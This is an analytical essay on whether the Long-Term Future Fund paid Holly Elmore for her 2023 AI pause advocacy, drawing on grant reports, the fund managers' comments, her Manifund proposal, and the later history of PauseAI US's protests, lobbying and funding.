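# Holly Elmore's 2023 AI pause organizing and the Long-Term Future Fund

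## What the public record shows about the money

In 2023 Holly Elmore left a full-time research job to organize a public campaign for a pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. She later founded the advocacy group PauseAI US. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that paid for work to reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI, listed no grant to Elmore in its published report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024. The only donor she named in her July 2023 funding proposal was Greg Colbourn.

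Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist and earned a PhD at Harvard. From 2014 to 2020 she helped run Harvard's groups for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. At the research organization Rethink Priorities, she studied wild animal welfare until she stopped believing the cause was promising. In her proposal on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund their projects, she wrote that the idea of pausing AI had inspired her when she was ready to change course. In a comment on Manifund (2023), she gave a second motive: she thought both technical researchers and policy specialists in AI safety were biased against political advocacy.

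In this debate, a pause means a halt to training more powerful frontier AI systems (the most capable of their time) until their developers can show they are safe. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Elmore thought the letter was imperfect but very effective. Her demand had no fixed end date, and AI companies would have to show their products were safe before they could continue. She put this to voters as "pause until it's safe" and also called it a "moratorium".

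The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds connected with effective altruism. It started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, and specialized in small, early projects, many by individuals without an organization. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. The fund relied largely on part-time managers whose main work was research, policy or running organizations. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why these managers stepped back in 2026. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a notice on the fund's old page, directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

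### The fund's report for 2023 and 2024

According to the LTFF's public payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the fund paid $5,363,105 in 141 grants over those 11 months, an average of about $38,000 each. Its managers had approved 159 applications and recommended $6,290,550 in funding. They do not explain the difference of 18 grants and $927,445, but some approved grants may not have reached the payment stage.

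The fund received 825 applications and accepted 19.3% of them. It rejected 153 at first look and accepted 23.7% of the remaining 672. At that overall rate, an application from Elmore, if she made one, would have had about a one-in-five chance. This estimate is crude because it averages over very different projects and over months when the fund had more or less money. The fund's standard for accepting proposals rose several times as cash ran short and peaked around September 2023.

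Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed the grants in the version they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. A few grants have a written explanation, and a long table gives the grantee, amount, purpose and award date for the others. Elmore is not named as a grantee or in any description of purpose. The descriptions matter because the fund sometimes paid an organization on a person's behalf. AI Safety Support Ltd., for example, received $50,000 for a researcher, Jay Bailey, and only the purpose column shows that the work was his.

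Twenty-five grantees, who received $790,251, asked the fund to keep their names out of its public reports. The reports list their grants as "Anonymous", with an amount and a purpose. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no public report at all, and their grants appear only in the totals.

The entries marked "Anonymous" do number the reported 25, but they add up to about $1,009,000, well above the reported $790,251. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the counts are safer to rely on than the sums.

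### What a missing name can show

The table rules out a publicly named LTFF grant to Elmore in this period, but she could have been paid and asked for privacy, as 38 of the 141 grantees (27%) did. Her name would also be missing if she never applied, if the managers turned her down, if they approved a grant but did not pay it, or if hers was one of the at least two applications they referred to other funders.

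Anyone who sought money for AI safety work in those months could have received a private grant, so the existence of such grants is no evidence that Elmore in particular received one.

Her absence from the named entries is some evidence that the LTFF did not pay her in this period. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that it did, and assumes that she would have asked for privacy about as often as other grantees. The chance of finding no name is 0.27 if the fund paid her and 1 if it did not, so the probability that it paid her, given that there is no name, is 0.27 / (0.27 + 1), or about 21%. The even odds are only an illustration, and a reader who starts at 20% ends at about 6%.

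The assumption about privacy could be wrong in either direction. Elmore was open about her funding. She publicly named her donor and promised to update her proposal if others came in, so she seems less likely than most to ask for anonymity. But someone replying for the fund in the comments on the forum post by Zhang and colleagues wrote that the "EA brand" made policy and advocacy grants difficult to publicize, so grants of the kind she wanted may be more common among the fund's private grants than among its public ones. I know of no good way to quantify either effect, and the 21% is best treated as a rough guide to the size of the update.

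The anonymous entries are too short to identify Elmore, even if one sounds like her. They range from a master's degree in New York to travel to a health-security conference in Sydney. A grantee's request for anonymity is also weak evidence of who they are. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, wrote that the fund had meant anonymity for personally sensitive cases and for work that could be dangerous to publicize, but suspected that some grantees asked for it because a public funding source can be annoying. Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants as a result, though at least one other manager disagreed.

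An entry in EA Funds' online database of public grants, or a statement from Elmore or the fund, could still settle whether the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave her a grant, and would supply the amount and date. A missing entry would be less conclusive. Under EA Funds' policy for the successor fund, private grants appear only in aggregated reports, not in the database. Without confirmation from one of these sources, there is no basis for calling Elmore an LTFF grantee or crediting the fund with her results.

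### The money Elmore reported

Elmore's own account of her finances is in the Manifund proposal, which she revised between July 7 and July 10, 2023. She asked for $85,000 to cover six months. The largest part, $50,000, was a salary at the San Francisco Bay Area's cost of living, and about $10,000 of it would go to self-employment tax. She added $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events, transportation, fees and supplies, and $15,000 as a buffer. (She called the buffer 20%; on a subtotal of $70,000 it is slightly over 21%.)

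The request was more than twice the LTFF's average grant. The salary was less unusual. Many of the fund's grants were stipends, which cover a person's living costs while they do a stated piece of work, and it paid Zachary Furman $40,000 and Danielle Ensign $60,000 for six months of research. The rest of Elmore's request was for travel, events and the buffer. A campaign needs travel and events more than a researcher working alone does.

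Elmore's plans for donors' money were fairly open-ended. She planned to get her bearings, support other groups working on AI regulation, try out public activities such as demonstrations, and possibly found an organization. She cited her years at Harvard as her most relevant experience. She had started a podcast and a career advising fellowship there, along with many projects that fizzled out. She thought others would be most grateful for her steadiness in keeping the groups alive when little was going on. She had also published scientific papers and kept a blog since 2016. She listed no earlier protest campaign and named machine learning and AI safety as the expertise she most lacked.

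The political side of the work limited who could pay for it. US charities with 501(c)(3) tax status may do only limited lobbying. In her comment on Manifund, Elmore worried that her proposal was out of scope for the site because it involved political advocacy. She then revised it to include only activities such a charity could fund, and warned that some might still count toward Manifund's lobbying allowance. She also said Manifund money would not go directly to lobbying or political campaigns. The final text may leave out some of what she first had in mind.

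Elmore was already living on a one-time gift from Colbourn, meant to cover two months of expenses. She did not give the amount. She had also opened a GoFundMe page for public donations "to see how well that goes". She had applied elsewhere for funding for the same six months but had not yet found another funder. She did not say where she had applied, so it is unclear whether the LTFF was included.

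If Elmore had no funder besides Colbourn on July 10, 2023, she is unlikely to have received an LTFF grant in the first ten weeks that the fund's report covers. Colbourn's two months of funding would have run out by early September, and the six months she wanted to fund next would have ended around March 2024. A grant for those six months would very probably fall within the report's period, so the report is the right place to look for one. The timing also means that she needed new money at about the time the LTFF's bar for funding was highest.

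The $85,000 was a request and doesn't show how much she received. Her account gives no figure for the gift or the GoFundMe page, so it can't be used to calculate a total for 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to her organization, with Elmore as primary investigator. The institute published that entry in May 2026, almost three years after she asked Manifund's donors to fund her first six months.

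## How the fund's managers judged grants for pause advocacy

The LTFF seems never to have published any reasoning about Elmore, but its managers did discuss advocacy in general. In September 2023, one of them favored funding work that would give safety researchers more time, while another was unsure whether a campaign for a moratorium would do good or harm. Their remarks give some idea of how the fund might have judged a proposal like hers, but they don't show whether it ever considered one.

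### The argument in Elmore's proposal

Elmore wrote in her Manifund proposal that public support for a pause was already "astonishingly high", but nobody had organized it. Environmentalism gets its political power from its many supporters who are not experts but understand the main issues. AI safety had no such group, and Elmore wanted to build one from what she called medium-information voters. Possible methods included an online forum, press articles, demonstrations, local politics and "stunts" such as suing AI companies for building weapons of mass destruction.

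She expected politicians to respond once they could see this support. AI companies had much easier access to officials than safety advocates did, but she didn't believe the companies could build a popular movement. She also expected public pressure to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss. With a full moratorium under discussion, weaker rules would look moderate and become easier to pass.

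For this last step, Elmore (2023) drew on her experience of animal advocacy. The Humane League campaigns for companies to make changes such as larger cages for farmed animals. She thought the group's success depended on more outspoken groups, such as PETA and Direct Action Everywhere, which told the public their strongest beliefs and acted on them. She called the Humane League's approach the "inside game", which seeks influence through access to officials and companies, and the other groups' approach the "outside game", which puts public pressure on them. She thought people in AI safety were attempting the inside game without the outside game, which left them at the mercy of the industry. Several people had told her they were afraid to do things AI companies disliked because the companies might stop cooperating with them.

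Elmore cited no poll in her proposal for the claim about public support. Even a large majority may not influence a politician if few of those voters would change their vote over the issue. Her case therefore depends mostly on whether organizing can get people to act on a common opinion, which she had not yet tried. The comparison with animal welfare is suggestive, but she gave no estimate of how much the outspoken groups had contributed. Larger cages are also a much smaller demand than a halt to a company's main business.

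The best argument for a small grant was probably that hardly anyone was taking the case for a moratorium to the public. This was why Elmore thought even her "first flailing steps" would help. The first organizer may well achieve more than the tenth would. Funding six months of work would also be a fairly cheap way to find out whether people would turn up.

### The risks she listed

Manifund asked applicants how their projects could do harm. Elmore thought the most serious technical objection was compute overhang, the concern that computing power and better algorithms could build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After a two-year halt to larger training runs, developers could get nine times as much from the same hardware, and they might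 also have more hardware. Safety researchers would face one large jump in capability instead of several smaller ones.

Elmore took this seriously but saw no better option. She did not believe researchers were on track to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) without more time. She also thought governments could restrict work on algorithms, though with more difficulty, and that this would seem more realistic as the idea of a moratorium spread. She accepted that an overhang could happen, but was betting that the extra time would do more good than the jump would do harm. That bet looks better for a pause that ends only when developers can show their systems are safe, as she wanted, than for one with a fixed end date. It looks worse if political support gives out early. Elmore said she did not think the case for waiting hinged on technical details,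 "hardware overhang issue perhaps notwithstanding", which is a large exception.

Others had warned Elmore that an extreme demand could discredit moderate ones. She answered that she didn't think social change worked that way, and that a group willing to push further generally makes other proposals look reasonable. This repeats her earlier claim about the Overton window, so it isn't separate evidence. Moderates may benefit if officials can tell them from the campaigners, but they may lose access if officials see one movement with one demand. Elmore planned to stay close to the policy groups so she could supply the kind of pressure they found useful. That would help with coordination, but it could also make the groups harder to tell apart.

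Her third concern was honesty, since people who think constantly about public relations may start to reason badly. Some in AI safety had avoided the public for this reason. Elmore replied that "pause until it's safe" is simple enough to present honestly to a large audience, whereas she would not want to campaign on alignment. This is plausible for the slogan, but a campaigner also has to explain how anyone would know that a system is safe, which leads back to alignment. Elmore conceded that taking the issue into politics might still have "many toxic effects", and she proposed no particular safeguard against them.

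### What the managers said in September 2023

That September the fund's managers spent several days answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zhang (2023) invited questions about how the fund made grants and any doubts donors had, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Greg Colbourn, who had paid for Elmore's first two months, asked whether the fund had considered funding work aimed directly at slowing AI down, such as advocacy for a global moratorium (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). He thought that alignment research would not produce results in time, and that this work was therefore by far the best use of the community's money.

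Lawrence Chan, who had recently joined as a fund manager, strongly agreed that governance work "along these lines" was important. He was interested in funding work that would buy time for alignment research, and had already done so through another program, Lightspeed Grants. But he wrote that the LTFF did little to seek out proposals, so it depended on the applications it received. Chan did not say which kinds of work he had in mind, and buying time includes much more than street protest.

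Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds, was "pretty unsure of the sign" of pause advocacy, meaning whether its overall effect would be good or bad. He doubted both the strategy and how people would carry it out. He thought he was more concerned about overhang than most of his colleagues, and he considered the slowdown plans that would avoid it very hard to achieve. He did not think his views were common at the fund, though he had discussed them in depth with only one other manager, Thomas Larsen.

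Colbourn suggested that a taboo could prevent an overhang, noting that governments do not constantly have to shut down secret human cloning laboratories. A moratorium on AI could last until there was a global consensus that more powerful models were safe. A lasting taboo would solve much of the problem, but the commercial and military rewards for breaking it would be far greater than for cloning, and a permanent global ban is harder to win than a short national one. Colbourn's reply did not resolve this trade-off, which was the subject of Parikh's objection.

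The disagreement also depended on how soon people expected very powerful AI. A questioner, apparently Colbourn again, argued that if there was at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, the fund should move most of its resources into buying time. One manager gave a median estimate of about 15 years. A manager also replied that moving the date for that 10% chance by a few years was unlikely to change the fund's decisions. If human-level AI is about 15 years away, research still has time to produce results, and a moratorium campaign has to compete with it for money.

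Zhang and other managers in the session said they disagreed most often about grants with large possible benefits and large possible harms. One said grants that could bring bad publicity were among the most controversial, but warned that the managers had been too busy to discuss many grants at all. Another had noticed more disagreement about outreach and some governance work than about technical research, because the path to any benefit was less direct. A protest campaign has all of these features, so it would probably have divided the managers, but that doesn't mean they would have rejected it.

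The fund explained further the following year, after a reader of the payout report by Zhang and colleagues asked why nearly all the grants were for technical work when the fund's website listed advocacy within its scope. The person who replied, who also brought up the "EA brand", said that the fund did not receive many applications for policy and advocacy, and that applicants were often better off joining one of the many good organizations already working in these areas. They added that the managers were very excited about the work and often tried to refer proposals they could not fund to other funders.

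The shortage of applications fits what Chan had said. But the fund did not publish how many advocacy proposals it received or what share it accepted, so outsiders cannot tell a lack of applicants from a reluctance to fund them. The advice to join an existing organization would also have been of limited use to Elmore, who wanted to organize the public because so few others were doing it.

### Limits on paying for lobbying

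US law bars 501(c)(3) charities from campaigning for or against candidates, but lets them lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their work. Charities that want a more precise limit can choose a spending test. Under this test, a charity that spends $500,000 a year on its mission may spend up to $100,000 of that on lobbying, including at most $25,000 on urging the public to press legislators. Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation. A demonstration about the dangers of AI usually would not count, but one that asks people to call their senators about a particular bill would. A demand for a moratorium might or might not count, depending on how specific it is.

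Manifund operated through a charity, and in July 2023 it was still working out how much of Elmore's project it could fund. Her edits to the proposal did not fully settle the question. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby much more freely than charities, but their donors generally cannot deduct gifts from tax. AIPN, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, sought $100,000 on Manifund in 2025 explicitly for lobbying, and about a fifth of its planned spending was for outside lobbying firms. Elmore was starting out alone, without either kind of organization.

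In 2023 the LTFF was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that handled its payments. Zhang said in the September session that this might prevent the fund from giving money to political projects aimed at legislation, though he was not certain. But much of what Elmore proposed did not legally count as lobbying.

When Parikh announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, he said that some of the grants he had been most excited about were legally complex, including work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, and that some created risks to the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, by then the fund's host. Over time he had changed which grants he would consider to suit the host's constraints. This is probably the clearest public evidence that legal and reputational concerns affected the fund's choices, though he was describing its whole history and gave no example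 from 2023. The page for the successor fund, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still lists advocacy among the work the fund supports.

### One enthusiast and a high bar

A grant did not need the support of every manager. Zhang and colleagues explained this when describing a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for people in AI safety. The manager who led the evaluation strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it were not convinced that it met the funding bar. The managers voted, and it passed. In general, the fund leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. The idea was that a few grants do most of the good, and a grant that one manager strongly supports is more likely to be among them than one that every manager mildly approves of.

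An organizer with one strong supporter at the fund could have done well under this rule. But being neutral about a grant is different from doubting whether it would do more good than harm. A manager who thinks a project could backfire has to consider harm that may be much greater than the loss of the grant money, which is all the fund would lose if the project achieved nothing.

A hypothetical $50,000 grant with a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 million worth of good, and otherwise no effect, is worth $100,000 on average, twice its cost. If it also has a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 million worth of harm, its average benefit is zero, and the fund has still spent the $50,000. This example shows why Parikh's kind of doubt could count for more than ordinary lack of interest.

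The Long-Term Future Fund was also very short of money in 2023. As its cash ran down, it put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants above its bar, which it would otherwise have funded. Applicants waited about two months on average for an answer, and one said in a comment that they had heard nothing after about four. A wait this long is hard on anyone who has left a job and has two months of expenses saved.

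Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund's acceptance rate fell from 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023 to 19.3% over the next 11 months. The higher funding bar was probably only one cause of the drop. One manager estimated that the number of applications had grown about fivefold in a year or two, and their average quality may have changed too.

By September 2023, when the bar for funding was at about its peak, the managers had decided to give nearly all their limited money to "alignment grants". They seem to have used the term loosely, since that month's awards included $32,653 to Morgan Simpson for white papers and case studies on AI governance. Still, a public campaign was far from the work they most wanted to fund. The bar later fell to about its early 2023 level, partly because of new donations, which Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, matched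 with two dollars for each dollar donated. The same proposal would probably have had a better chance in early 2024 than in September 2023.

### Communication work the fund did support

The grant most like Elmore's request in size and timing went to Palisade Research in July 2023, the month she published her proposal. Zhang and colleagues list $98,000 for six months to cover startup costs and a stipend for its founder, Jeffrey Ladish. That was about $16,300 a month, compared with $14,200 in Elmore's budget. Ladish planned to study how attackers could use AI and to build two or three demonstrations for policymakers in time for Senator Chuck Schumer's effort to write an AI bill. The fund was therefore willing to pay the founder of a new group whose work was meant to inform legislation. But officials could judge Palisade's technical evidence without knowing how many voters cared, whereas Elmore's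 influence would depend on how many people she could organize.

Existential Risk Observatory received $24,484 from the fund in December 2023 for events with experts, politicians and journalists. The grant's stated purpose was "to inform and influence policymaking", so the fund had no general objection to seeking political influence. The events brought experts together with people who already had some access to power, whereas a protest organizer recruits the public to pressure such people from outside, usually with one specific demand. The grant was also less than a third of what Elmore wanted.

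Robert Miles had a much larger public audience. The fund gave him $121,575 for a year of videos and other outreach, including a $71,000 stipend, and his videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views. The managers had supported him for years and valued how faithfully he presented researchers' ideas. They renewed his support even though he had released no new videos for about a year, which suggests that they gave a track record considerable weight. Elmore had organized student groups for six years but had no comparable record in AI. A manager could also support Miles's videos without having a view on a pause, because they mainly explain the risks of AI, while protesters call for a particular policy.

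Besides Miles, the fund also supported an anonymous grantee, who received $59,223 in July 2023 for a YouTube channel about AI for the general public. None of the public grant descriptions mentions a protest or a campaign for a pause, although the 13 grants left out of the fund's public reports could include one. To support Elmore, a manager would have needed to believe that both public understanding of the risks and public pressure for a pause were useful.

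### The dispute with Open Philanthropy

Elmore has since alleged that in 2023 Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She called its reasons nonsensical and accused it of lying to her to serve the interests of the AI company Anthropic. She did not say what the reasons were or give evidence for the motive. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its own account of the exchange.

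An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking in a personal capacity, was unsure what to think of Elmore's work but saw real value in making people aware that AI could cause a catastrophe. The employee considered calling specifically for a pause more complicated. The public seemed to be in favor, and the demand might start useful discussion of narrower rules, but the experts whom policymakers trust might react badly. The employee also worried that activists of this kind sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. Open Philanthropy had funded other policy advocacy, by the Institute for Progress and Sam Hammond, and the employee praised both for their record of communicating policy ideas to key audiences.

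These doubts are similar to Parikh's and to the risks Elmore herself listed. A funder who held them could plausibly turn down pause advocacy without a hidden motive, but the doubts are not evidence of what anyone told her in 2023.

Open Philanthropy's refusal, if it happened as Elmore described, was also not the LTFF's decision. The two organizations were closely linked, and Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF until that autumn, also worked at Open Philanthropy. But the fund began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to make its judgments more independent. One LTFF manager said in the Zhang session that Open Philanthropy's opinion of a project did not play a large part in their own assessment. The manager did spend less time checking for reputational risks when Open Philanthropy had already funded the work, so a pause campaign without that funding would have needed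 the full check.

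## What Elmore's organizing led to

In a 2023 newsletter, Manifund listed Elmore's proposal among its favorites and praised her "stellar" track record. One reader, who also admired her, thought the praise went too far and didn't accept that opening a GoFundMe page was evidence she would do well. The newsletter's author replied that if she got the money, he expected to be happy about it a year later. The reader expected her "to mostly fail because I think most advocacy mostly fails". Elmore thought the challenge was fair and agreed that her research at Rethink Priorities had not been unusually valuable.

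Both predictions could come true, and the critic added that the author would probably still consider the grant reasonable after a year. A donor can be content with a long shot that failed, so a donor's satisfaction is weak evidence of results. It is more useful to ask separately whether Elmore did the work she proposed, whether she built an organization that lasted, and whether she changed public opinion or policy. The evidence is good on the first question, fairly good on the second and very thin on the third.

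### The first protests

Elmore held her first protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, sometime between July and November 2023. She objected to the company releasing its language models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer can't take them back. She put the turnout at 25 in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview. The press was far more interested than she had expected. She suspected that many journalists already had complaints about Meta and that the protest gave them a story to attach those complaints to.

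The second protest, one of seven around the world, took place in a San Francisco park ahead of the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The protesters wanted the summit to stay focused on safety, because officials had also been talking about not holding back industry. Elmore did not mention the turnout. The protesters' orange shirts got some attention online, but fewer journalists took an interest than she had hoped, and she found the impact much less clear.

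Elmore had two explanations: the first protest had been a novelty, and a dispute with a company outside its office is easier to follow than a message about a meeting in another country. Two events are too few to tell these explanations apart, but she chose OpenAI as her next target partly because of the second explanation.

That protest took place at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on February 12, 2024. Elmore had planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company. After news came out that OpenAI had revised its usage policy and was working with the Pentagon, she made reversing the policy change the "small ask", a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to cover an event. The "big ask" was still a pause. Elmore called the protest a success but gave no turnout figure in her account of it.

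Elmore later complained that people in effective altruism had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. She had a point, since far more people may agree with a protest than attend it. But she told donors that she could turn agreement into visible pressure, and turnout matters for that.

### The mistake in the OpenAI press release

In her press release, Elmore used the word "charter" for both OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's guiding principles, and its usage policy, which covers what people may do with its products. She therefore appeared to accuse OpenAI of going back on its basic principles when the company had changed only the policy. She made the same mistake in speech, which probably explains the heading "A Change In OpenAI's Charter" in the outline of her interview with The Inside View.

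When Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down copies, corrected them with a note about the earlier wording, and told the protesters in their group chat. She kept the small request because OpenAI really had changed its policy on military work.

One protester thought Elmore should have done more. He had told her almost two weeks earlier that the messaging might mislead people. On the evening of the protest he sent her a draft post that, by her account, accused her of deceptive practices and called for ways to stop prominent members of the effective altruism community from acting alone. Elmore replied that she had made a careless mistake and handled it honorably. She also said that PauseAI US was not an effective altruism organization and would not seek the community's approval for its work. The two later disagreed publicly about what she had told him privately before the protest.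 He offered to show the messages to a third party. Another commenter thought they had probably misunderstood each other.

The error seems unlikely to have been deliberate, because Elmore announced it to her own protesters. But it does support a milder worry about paying one person to run a campaign, because volunteers had proofread the release without catching a false statement about a company, and Elmore was otherwise handling the media alone. She decided that her first employee would check all future communications.

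### The founding of PauseAI US

Elmore was still incorporating PauseAI US when she spoke to The Inside View, shortly before the OpenAI protest. By August 2024, the group had an organizer, Felix De Simone, lobbying in Washington, so it probably became a formal organization between February and August 2024, though she had used the name earlier. In a comment on the group's fundraising page, PauseAI US (2024), she wrote that the project she had proposed as an individual "evolved into the org".

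According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the original PauseAI, often called PauseAI Global, in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, about two months before Elmore's proposal. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The American group was a separate legal entity, partly because it lobbied and had to follow US rules.

In 2024, a donor asked whether he should support PauseAI US or PauseAI Global. Elmore recommended PauseAI US, her own group, but admitted that she was biased. PauseAI US had three full-time employees, including a lobbyist, and PauseAI Global had none. She thought PauseAI Global had the better website and online community, but that local groups meeting in person would grow faster. Meindertsma's PauseAI Global also lists the February 2024 protest at OpenAI among its milestones, so adding up the two groups' achievements would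 count it twice.

Elmore also broke with two activists who wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The two founded Stop AI in 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and has always been nonviolent.

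Excluding them did not protect PauseAI US from suspicion. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI Global's online forum over two years. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, and Elmore said her group organized on separate channels. Goldman also quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, who argued that constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalize anxious young followers even without explicit calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Nothing in Goldman's account suggests that PauseAI US was involved in the attack, but Elmore had to answer questions about it while preparing a demonstration at the Capitol.

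### Lobbying and a shortage of money in 2024

By November 2024, De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices by his own count, choosing members of both parties and of committees that dealt with technology. He planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. Many of the staff he met had never heard the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, so he thought even a small group could shape their first impression of it. He had met with about 60 state legislative offices during environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and both states passed the bills he supported. However, he was new to Congress, and his meetings there might not lead to votes.

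The group also ran workshops where volunteers wrote to officials, including California legislators considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

By then the group was running out of money. It had received several early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, but the fund gave it nothing in its main round. Elmore had not expected this, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of 2024. Its yearly budget was about $295,000, including $260,000 for salaries. She asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025.

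PauseAI US survived its first funding crisis by raising about $100,000. Most of that was one bitcoin, then worth $90,000, from Colbourn, who already believed in the cause and had paid for Elmore's first two months in 2023. The organization had yet to show that it could persuade a range of funders.

Elmore was also subsidizing the group. She was still owed salary from before it formally existed, had given up more when it could not afford to pay her, and was donating some of what it owed her. The donations therefore understate what the work cost.

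For the first half of 2025, Elmore promised a protest every quarter, monthly leafleting and social events, and at least two lobbying events. These commitments are easy to check, but they all concern activity rather than results. One commenter suggested a bet, settled by an outside judge, on whether the group would have any notable success within five years. Someone, apparently Elmore, replied that such a bet would waste time because few clear predictions would help a donor decide. That may be true, but it left donors with little besides activity to judge her by.

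### Growth and a split in 2026

In late 2025, Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000. She called this in line with the previous year, though it was about 50% more than the budget in her 2024 appeal. She still had a staff of three and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026 to hire more people. She wrote that the group had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $200,000 grant that the Future of Life Institute published in May 2026 would cover about 45% of the $440,000 budget. The grant's stated purpose was to raise public awareness and build community engagement, with no mention of a policy the group had to win.

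Elmore has also complained of people in effective altruism "denying my grant applications" because they disliked protests. She did not say which funders she meant, so it is unclear whether the Long-Term Future Fund was one of them.

The group's largest event in Washington was probably PauseCon, a conference for volunteers in April 2026. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant who had worked on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a sympathetic but fairly careful account. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 volunteers, some from as far away as Alaska. This figure counts volunteers, so it can't be compared directly with his 16 meetings in 2024, which he counted by office. The volunteers asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, and for members of Congress to speak publicly about the risk of extinction.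 They also made a more moderate request, for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that was then stuck in committee.

The participant had expected to disagree with the group more, and came away wanting to see more work like it. But the meetings were hard to judge, since congressional staff are polite to everyone. Few people outside the protest at the Capitol noticed it. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year.

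Later in 2026, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is a volunteer's post about the decision, with a long discussion below it. PauseAI Global said it would criticize harmful actions, but it condemned attacks on people's character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore had written that working for AI companies or defending them was wrong, and had called for "Nuremberg" trials of their employees.

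Some commenters found the new rule absurd because they saw people's actions as the best evidence of their character. Others agreed with the break. One had hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because he thought it shared Elmore's approach, and another expected PauseAI US to lose so many funders that it might close. Elmore's defenders thought she made it easier for others to criticize AI companies. These are individual reactions, and nobody has counted the volunteers or donors she attracted and lost. Still, the dispute is some evidence against her theory that outspoken groups help moderate ones, because the more moderate group decided it was better off without her.

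### Whether the protests changed minds

No published study appears to have measured whether Elmore's protests changed anyone's opinion. Support for a pause is a poor measure of her success because it was high before she started. She told The Inside View that polls showing "wild support" helped persuade her to begin. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but did not yet consider it extremely important. Elmore set out to solve roughly that problem, so a useful study would ask people how much AI matters to their vote as well as whether they favor a pause.

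Ordinary polls would almost certainly miss the effect of a small protest. Suppose one adult in 20 in a city sees coverage of it, and the coverage raises support among them by five percentage points. Support across the city then rises by a quarter of a point. If support started near 70%, pollsters would need more than 500,000 people in each of two polls, one before the protest and one after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

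An experiment would be much cheaper. Researchers could show a news report about the protest to a random half of participants and an unrelated report to the others. About 1,300 people in each half would be enough to detect the same five-point effect. The experiment would measure only how the coverage affects people who see it, so the researchers would also need to find out how many people see it and whether the effect lasts.

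Some of Elmore's supporters call her theory about outspoken groups the "radical flank effect". One commenter on the post about the split said most scholars of social movements believed in it, but admitted not having looked into the research. Another doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked well for animal advocates. Neither offered data on AI.

There is no treaty to halt frontier AI, but Elmore maintained in 2024 that her group could do good without one, mostly by helping weaker measures pass. This is reasonable but hard to test, since almost any new AI rule could count as a partial success. The idea of a pause has moved closer to ordinary politics. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026), for example, covers US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed's support for one. But AI had changed enormously since 2023, and voters and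 candidates had many reasons to worry about it that were unrelated to protests.

### Why no early payment can take the credit

Protests also grew where Elmore was not in charge. More than 300 people marched through London on February 28, 2026, according to PauseAI (2026). Its British branch organized the march with Pull the Plug and other groups. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the branch's protests had doubled about every seven months. That is slightly more than a threefold increase per year, which a few events could produce by chance. The branch also had its own director and money from PauseAI Global, so its growth is hard to trace to anyone who paid Elmore in 2023.

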